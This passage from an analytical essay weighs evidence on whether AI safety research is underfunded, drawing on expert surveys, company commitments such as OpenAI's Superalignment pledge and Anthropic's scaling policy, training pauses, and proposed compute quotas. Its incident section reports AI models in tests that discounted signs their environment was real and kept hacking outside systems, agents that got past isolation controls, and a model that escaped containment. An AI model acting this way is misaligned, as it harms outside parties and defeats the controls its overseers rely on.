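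Even if people are scarcer than money, the field may still have too little of both. US agencies value preventing a death at $10 million, so $1 billion of safety research is worth its cost if it prevents 100 expected deaths. That would mean lowering each US resident's risk of death by about 0.00003 percentage points. This is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but the calculation applies to the budget as a whole. The next $1 billion could achieve much less than the first if the same few hundred people have to spend it.

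Many of Anthropic's employees become free to give away most of their shares in spring 2027, which should test whether a shortage of money is limiting safety research. Funding could then rise sharply while the numbers of grantmakers and experienced researchers stay nearly the same. If money was the constraint, nonprofits should soon hire more people and start more projects. Otherwise, salaries should rise faster than staff numbers, or the gifts should stay in donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later.

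A funder could get a clearer answer about whether a lack of money is holding back safety research by running a lottery. It would take, say, 100 proposals that it had narrowly rejected and fund 50 of them at random. Two years later, reviewers who didn't know which teams had been funded would judge the work of all 100. If the funded teams had done much more useful work, a lack of money was still holding the field back. If many of them had failed to hire anyone or to get access to the models they needed, the funder could learn from their records which of these obstacles was holding the field back.

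## Surveys of what researchers think should be prioritised

One way to test whether safety research gets too little support is to ask AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. The research group AI Impacts has done this in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 round, published in September 2026, 72% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

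### The question and the answers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that in 2023 AI Impacts contacted every author it could find from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 took part. Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, so only 1,329 answered the one about safety research.

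AI Impacts defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. Its examples included making models easier to interpret for the sake of safety, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. Respondents chose how much society should prioritise such research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized".

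| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 6% | 6% |
| About the same | 41% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 12% | 34% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Between the two surveys, the share answering "more" hardly changed, while the share answering "about the same" fell by nearly half and the share answering "much more" almost tripled.

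Adding the last two rows gives 47% for 2016, though Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later put it at 49%. The total was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise between those rounds is too large to be chance. The changes since then are small enough to be chance. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports 1,580 respondents in the 2024 round, and even if all of them answered this question, chance could easily explain a rise from 70% to 72%.

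Most of the shift therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since the 2022 round closed that August. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already found significantly more support for prioritising safety in a 2019 survey than in 2016, though they warn that the surveys' different definitions may explain the increase.

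Researchers compare the amount of safety research they want with whatever exists when they answer, so a steady 70% doesn't mean they want the same amount every year. Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its funding since 2024, so the 2024 answers don't show whether researchers would consider today's level enough. Alexander expects a new survey to find more support. Support may have grown after a year of incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, but the extra money could also have satisfied some people.

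### Adding bias to the list

In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether its list of examples affected the answers. A random half of the respondents saw an extra example, developing ways to find, measure and reduce bias in AI models. The addition might have raised support among researchers who worry about discrimination by current systems but doubt that AI could cause extinction.

The two groups' average answers did not detectably differ. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564), which is about 0.03 points on the five-point scale, so they combined the groups. With 1,329 answers, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.15 points.

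But both lists were broad, so a researcher who wants more work on existential risk and one who wants better policy advice could both answer "much more". No respondent saw a narrower list, such as one restricted to alignment.

Respondents were less supportive when the same survey asked narrower questions. AI Impacts summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI given a slightly wrong objective may do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

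Someone could consistently hold all these views and still want more safety research. A problem that is as valuable as the others but has far fewer people working on it should probably get more people. But researchers seem less enthusiastic about safety research when they have to compare it with something else.

### The 85% who didn't answer

The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. If researchers who care about safety were much more likely to reply, the finding that 70% of respondents wanted more safety research could be misleading. A majority of everyone contacted would still want more unless the share among non-respondents was below about 46%, which is about 24 percentage points lower than among respondents.

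AI Impacts thinks a large bias is unlikely. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. The *FAQ* also notes that a similar recent survey had a response rate of only 4%.

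Their best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This evidence concerns the extinction estimates, but a similar check is possible for support for safety research. About 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about these impacts. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, leaving them out would lower the share of respondents who want it only from 70% to about 67%.

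The known differences between respondents and non-respondents matter more here than for forecasts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry researchers are the most likely to know how AI companies divide their staff and compute. Alexander cites the survey to show that concern about AI isn't a marketing ploy by the companies, and having fewer industry researchers in the sample strengthens that argument. But it also makes the survey a weaker guide to whether the companies spend too little on safety.

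The survey also had an interested funder, Coefficient Giving, which paid for it together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The organisers reply that such surveys are easy to fund, so they have little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. They have also published the questions and anonymised answers, so sceptics can check the analysis.

Selection bias is a much bigger problem when organisers survey only people they invited for their work on safety. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the median in AI Impacts' survey. People who already think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of reducing it, so their answers are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

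### What "more" leaves out

A respondent who would raise safety's share of a company's research compute from 6% to 7% and one who would raise it to 50% might both answer "more". The word "society" also doesn't specify who should pay. It could mean companies, governments, foundations or universities, and a respondent who wants a larger government grant programme may think companies already do enough.

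Respondents also had little way of knowing how much safety research companies were doing. Anthropic published its estimate of 6% only in September 2026, two years after the latest round. Some may have answered "more" because they thought the share was 1%, and others "about the same" because they thought it was 20%.

AI Impacts didn't ask respondents what they would give up for more safety research, which might include faster progress. In 2023 it did ask 675 respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. At least half of the people who wanted more safety research therefore seem not to have wanted AI to slow down. Researchers may have changed their minds since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*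 (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because slowing the most advanced projects is different from slowing AI everywhere.

A better question would state the current budget and what an increase would displace. It could ask, "A company uses 6% of its research compute for safety. What share would you choose, if every additional unit came from capability research?" The starting figure would influence people's answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. To account for this, the organisers could describe hypothetical companies with different starting shares to different respondents. If people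 shown 2%, 6% and 20% all asked for about twice the figure they saw, they would have no particular amount in mind. If they all chose about 15%, their answers would be a real estimate of how much is enough.

### Which safety research?

Even a large increase could go to the wrong projects. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports how specialists from industry, academia and civil society rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research, in 20 categories, for importance and tractability (how much progress researchers could realistically make). Each area's score for promise was the product of the two ratings.

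The 53 experts in *Expert Survey* put early warning and monitoring of AI risks among the most promising directions. They also favoured tests for specific dangerous capabilities (such as helping with weapons, hacking or deceiving people), research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents.

The score doesn't include how many people already work on an area, so a high score doesn't mean that the area is neglected. Suppose experts give agent oversight 4 out of 5 for importance and 4 for tractability, for a score of 16, and give a theoretical problem 4 and 3, for a score of 12. If 400 people work on the first and 10 on the second, the next researcher would probably achieve more on the second.

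Companies already have reasons to fund some of the areas that experts rate highly, as OpenAI's spending on monitoring suggests. Finding the neglected areas would require comparing the experts' scores with the staff, money and compute devoted to each of the 105 areas. Those with high scores and few resources would be the best candidates for outside funding. If most of them produced results that are hard to measure or sell, that would support the view that incentives explain the neglect.

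### Company staff and the public

Surveys of AI companies' employees would fill the largest gap in AI Impacts' sample. The closest substitute so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The signatories write that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, much as the race models assume. This testimony is useful, but only people who agree with a petition sign it, and this one concerns the pace of development, not the safety budget.

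Anthropic surveyed its employees and US adults about AI's future abilities and its effect on jobs, and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but the main findings don't cover safety spending. A company could use a similar survey to ask employees whether they have seen a safety project lose staff or compute to a product launch, which they would know better than outside researchers.

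The American public is also worried, but pollsters have mostly asked about speed and control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People with these views might want companies to spend more on safety research, or might just want them to build less.

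### Two explanations for the same answer

Most AI researchers say they want more safety research, but company executives, foundations and governments set the budgets. Bad incentives could be keeping spending too low, with researchers seeing a need that funders have reasons to ignore. But researchers might give the same answer if spending were about right, because people in most professions would probably say that society should do more to make their work safe if they didn't have to pay for it themselves.

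AI Impacts could help separate these explanations by asking the same question about research on medical uses of AI, cheaper computing and AI for education. If 70% of respondents wanted more of each, their answer about safety would mean little. It could also tell respondents how much funding each of these fields and safety gets now, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among them. If most respondents still moved money to safety, the case that it is underfunded would be much stronger, because they would be giving up other research they value. Their answers still wouldn't explain why the people who set the budgets choose differently.

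## Cases in which companies kept, changed or dropped safety commitments

A company's public promises have dates, so outsiders can compare them with what it did once keeping them meant giving something up. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have both retreated from safety commitments but have also accepted delays that no law required.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer such a system, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

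The pledge was smaller than it seems because it was based only on the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips, the team was promised 20,000, which would be only 5% of the total once OpenAI had 400,000. The pledge also set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have given the team little at first and more later.

The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point", according to OODA Loop. He complained that the team had too few resources and too little say over the company's work, according to Palazzolo's summary in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied by thanking him for his contributions. The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the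 team and would fold it into its wider research.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. Quartz reported that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions. A team member quoted by OODA Loop said these refusals stopped people from doing their work. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share of compute was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

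The accounts agree, but most of the sources are anonymous and some may be the same people. The size of the shortfall also depends on what the 1% to 2% is a share of. If it was 1.5% of a stock that had grown to 400,000 chips, the team had 6,000 chips, or 6% of what OpenAI owned when it made the pledge, which is still far below 20%. OpenAI had more than three years left to make up the difference, but that defence became much harder to argue once it had dissolved the team.

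Neglect of safety isn't the only possible explanation. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023, so Altman had a reason to break up the team even if he valued its research. Chips were also scarce, and OpenAI may have refused other teams' requests for them just as often. Dated records of the team's requests would help, because if managers were already refusing them in the summer of 2023, Altman's quarrel with Sutskever can't be the main reason.

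The pledge makes this an unusually good candidate for an outer-loop failure in the broad sense. When OpenAI announced the research and promised the compute, it showed that somebody had proposed the work in time and that it could pay for it. Nobody has shown that the work would probably have succeeded. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, within the pledge's four years, but there is no good evidence that a fully funded Superalignment team would have prevented the break-in.

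### OpenAI's safety staff after Superalignment

By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Researchers who move to another laboratory can continue the same work, as Leike did at Anthropic. But OpenAI still loses people who might have objected to a release, and a count of the field's researchers doesn't show this loss.

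Altman later told the New Yorker that he felt little affinity with much traditional AI safety work. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as quoted by Tech Brew. This commitment is much vaguer than the 2023 pledge, so OpenAI could hardly break it.

OpenAI changed direction in August 2026 by moving resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's statement that month describes work on secure research environments, monitoring and alignment. The company doesn't appear to have replaced its 20% pledge with a new figure for alignment research, so outsiders can't compare its current effort with what it promised in 2023.

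### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

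In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of the announcement, lists three more specific reasons: capability thresholds were blurrier than Anthropic had expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher safety levels.

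Anthropic may instead have dropped the promise because keeping it was about to hurt its business. A promise to stop at a dangerous level barely constrains a company whose models are far below that level. By 2026 Anthropic's models were much closer to it, and stopping could have meant losing customers to OpenAI and Google.

This explanation is nearly the same as Anthropic's last reason, though it sounds more like an accusation than an excuse. A company that says it can't maintain strong safeguards unless its rivals adopt them too is describing the problem in the race models. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments, even if Anthropic was sincere. The blurred thresholds are a separate problem. They would have been a reason to rewrite the tests for dangerous capabilities, but they don't by themselves explain why a company would need commitments that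 refer to competitors.

Changing a safety commitment is an outer-loop failure only if the new policy allows an unsafe system that the old one would have stopped, and nobody appears to have identified such a system. Under its old policy, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. MarketNews reports that Anthropic believes the policy also led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones and influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

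Anthropic announced the change, whereas the public learned about the Superalignment team's missing compute from people who had worked with the team. But a company that enforces its own policy can keep changing it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Some of these may have made the policy stricter, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission for any of them.

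### OpenAI stops training twice

The first sign of OpenAI's change of direction came on August 7, 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra, its next model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown, including the two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest models.

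OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Other pressures were growing at the same time. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. OpenAI might have slowed down partly to avoid a law it would have liked even less.

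A shortage of chips is another possible explanation. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers. A shortage explains September better than August, because most of the demand came after OpenAI released Astra.

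The release also limits what we can learn from the August pause. OpenAI was selling the model within five weeks of saying that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. That may have been reasonable if the safeguards it added in those weeks were good enough. But if OpenAI had planned to release Astra in early September anyway, the pause delayed the release little, if at all. We would need the original schedule and the test results to know whether either was the case.

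According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On September 20 an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Before any agreement with its rivals existed, OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

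During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

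The second pause delayed training, but it also produced safety measures that remain useful after training resumes. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures raise the question of whether OpenAI could have introduced them before September 20.

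### Amodei's two essays

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. Anthropic announced a delay without a prior incident, after its chief executive had spent the autumn arguing that the whole industry should slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

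Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. In Amodei's view, current models are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators.

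In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A leader gains if everybody slows down by the same amount, because it stays in front. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. But Altman's and Elon Musk's responses don't fit the objection very well, because both reacted favourably, according to Karpf, even though their companies were behind.

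In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

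Anthropic took several other steps as well:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people in capability research.
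- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This took a lot of work, and the number also shows how much needed repair at a company that already had a reputation for caution.

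Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when its safeguards fell short, it voluntarily delayed a model for almost exactly that reason. A weaker written policy doesn't always mean weaker conduct, but a company's conduct one year is little guarantee of what it will do the next.

### Was the delay a sacrifice?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay caused the rise, safety was good business, much as in Tsoy's model. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an AI breakthrough against encryption at Anthropic, which the company hasn't confirmed. Investors may have bought shares because of the rumours, or because they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was confident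 in its current models.

Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. The company recruits partly on its reputation for safety, so it also had a commercial reason to win some of them back.

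A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, because Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if the delay were fake, someone inside the company would probably reveal it. The staff transfers are harder to explain as normal practice, because researchers who have left capability teams indefinitely can't help with the next model in January.

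Rivals' troubles may have made the delay less of a competitive disadvantage. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company is more willing to slow down when it sees its rival do so. Google DeepMind fits this explanation less well. According to Constantin, it had credited AI self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models only the day before.

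Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that this leads other companies to follow. When recruits accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. One company's restraint could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and Amodei has a strong interest in the claim being true. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

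Amodei still rejects a full pause. One commenter defends this position with an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. Anthropic would double the risk, from 20% to 40%, by dropping out alone. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all do, each will conclude that it should continue, even if they would all be safer stopping together.

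### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic has not delayed the rest of its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods and use them in January.

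The 14-day wait would have the larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of waiting periods.

| Measure | Who made the estimate | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Lifland | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
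| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait, the rule Amodei proposes for the industry | Lifland | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones as for the 14-day wait |

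These estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, researchers waiting to use a new system keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), who thinks AI development should stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so Anthropic's experiment would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, even if researchers couldn't use the previous system in the meantime.

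Anthropic said it was delaying the run to secure the model and improve its alignment, and it could do both without postponing dangerous capabilities. If the extra six weeks let it fix a fault before training begins, the next model will be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. The figure of two to three days gained is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic has slowed the race. It is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because in Gan's terms it covers only the change in pace and leaves out any growth in safety knowledge.

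Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Lifland doubts that a delay this long is enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. It would rather pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring that about.

### One incident with two faults

The incidents behind these decisions are useful cases for working out who or what was at fault. In 2026, several companies' models entered real outside systems while the companies were testing the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9.

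*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which people told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but had misconfigured the tests, which left the models connected to the internet. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

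The models had been told that nothing was real, which was a good excuse at first but became weaker as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Similarly, someone told that a building is empty can be forgiven for starting to demolish it, but not for continuing after hearing voices inside.

Both faults were necessary for the harm. Suppose 2% of tests are misconfigured, and a model goes too far in 5% of those. One test in a thousand then harms an outsider. Halving either percentage would halve the harm, and removing either fault would end it, so it makes no sense to say that the model was, say, 70% responsible. The contest and the externality in Gan's race model also multiply each other.

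If Anthropic corrected only the test settings, the same recklessness could appear later in a customer's agent, which is supposed to have internet access. Correcting only the model would leave the same gap in the tests for the next model that behaves badly.

A misconfigured test is an institutional fault, but it is an outer-loop failure only if somebody's decision led to it. Checking this requires records that mostly aren't public.

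| What dated records might show | What kind of failure it would be |
|---|---|
| An engineer ran a reliable check on the test settings but misread the result | An operational mistake |
| Managers skipped the check to save time | Outer-loop, strict sense |
| The company had a tested method that made models stop when they saw signs of a real system, and left it out | Outer-loop, strict sense, and the cause of the technical fault |
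| The company had cancelled research that would probably have produced such a method | Outer-loop, broad sense |

OpenAI's case differs because part of the exposure was deliberate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking abilities. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they got past controls meant to isolate them. Reducing the safeguards was defensible, since testing a model that refuses hacking tasks reveals little about what it can do. But it made isolation more important. The institutional question is whether OpenAI had stronger isolation available and chose not to use it.

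The escape on September 20 is the stronger case for institutional fault, even though it did less harm. In July OpenAI could say that it hadn't expected its controls to fail in this way. By September it had investigated one escape and publicly announced that it was securing its research environments. Less than two months after the second escape, it described training without live internet access. If OpenAI could have made that change in August, it knew about the danger and had a remedy before the second escape. If the change needed several weeks of engineering, OpenAI may have been working as fast as it could, though it could still have kept training paused until the work was finished.

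In his September essay, Amodei argued for applying this standard more widely. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company that has the same kind of escape after that essay can't reasonably claim it had no warning.

### Which cases become public

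These cases cannot show how often companies keep their safety commitments, because broken commitments attract more attention than kept ones. Suppose a company makes 50 commitments and keeps 45. If reporters cover four of the five it broke and three of the 45 it kept, a reader will see four failures in seven cases and conclude that the company usually breaks its commitments.

Two watchdog groups compiled "The OpenAI Files" from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's leadership and its attention to safety (Fortune, 2025). Everything in it may be accurate, but the groups set out to document problems and had little reason to include safety reviews that went well.

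The selection of cases can also hide failures, because developers that say little about safety have few commitments to keep, change or drop. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly every example here partly because they made specific commitments and published accounts of their incidents. Judging companies only by broken promises would discourage others from making any.

The people who describe these events have their own interests. Departing employees may want to justify leaving, and some join a competitor. But they also give up a well-paid job and may risk being sued, which makes a trivial or invented complaint less likely. Companies want to reassure customers, investors and legislators, but they have the records of what happened. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its models behaved recklessly or Leike's criticism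 of a company he had helped to build.

Even complete records wouldn't show what would have happened if the companies had chosen differently. Nobody knows what the Superalignment team would have discovered with 20% of the compute, or what Anthropic's next model would have done if training had started in November. If that model causes no serious accident, that will be very weak evidence that the delay helped, because an unsafe system can work many times before it fails, as NASA's space shuttles did on 24 flights before the Challenger disaster.

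## Rules meant to change the incentives, and the evidence for them

OpenAI and Anthropic could both retreat from safety commitments without anyone else's agreement. A rule could remove that freedom or penalise companies for using it. Governments have tried few of the rules now proposed for AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from theoretical models and other industries.

### A required share for safety research

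The most direct remedy for underfunded safety research is to require companies to fund it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. No government appears to have required this. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, yet it estimates that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, which suggests that the change would be large even there.

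*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a smaller share, 25% of compute, that would apply only once AI reaches 205 points on the ECI. The ECI is an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant.

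The trigger of 205 is consistent with a comparison of disasters in the same post. ptd estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion in damage and that a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, caused $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. The hack's damage would have to double about seven or eight times to match Chernobyl's, which adds 34 to 39 points and gives a score between 203 and 208.

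ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because a reactor's safety costs pay largely for equipment in that one plant. They resemble OpenAI's spending on monitoring more than research that would help every later system.

A bigger problem is that the requirement would start late. ptd cites an estimate that AI will surpass top human experts at a score of about 210, and calls the proposal "obviously, not enough". By Gan's formula, raising the safety share of total compute from 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. If a company did this for all 18 months of Gan's takeoff, the hazard at the end would be 62% lower for the same capability and pace, compared with 15% lower if it did so only for the last three months. ptd mainly hopes to set a precedent that companies might accept.

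One reason to wait before committing to a safety share would be that nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan finds that, among rules with a constant safety share, committing before this is known is only slightly worse than waiting, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

### Relabelling

A company that has to meet a safety quota can start by relabeling work it already does. If it counted research that also improves its products, it could report that a much larger share of its computing power goes to safety without reallocating any of it.

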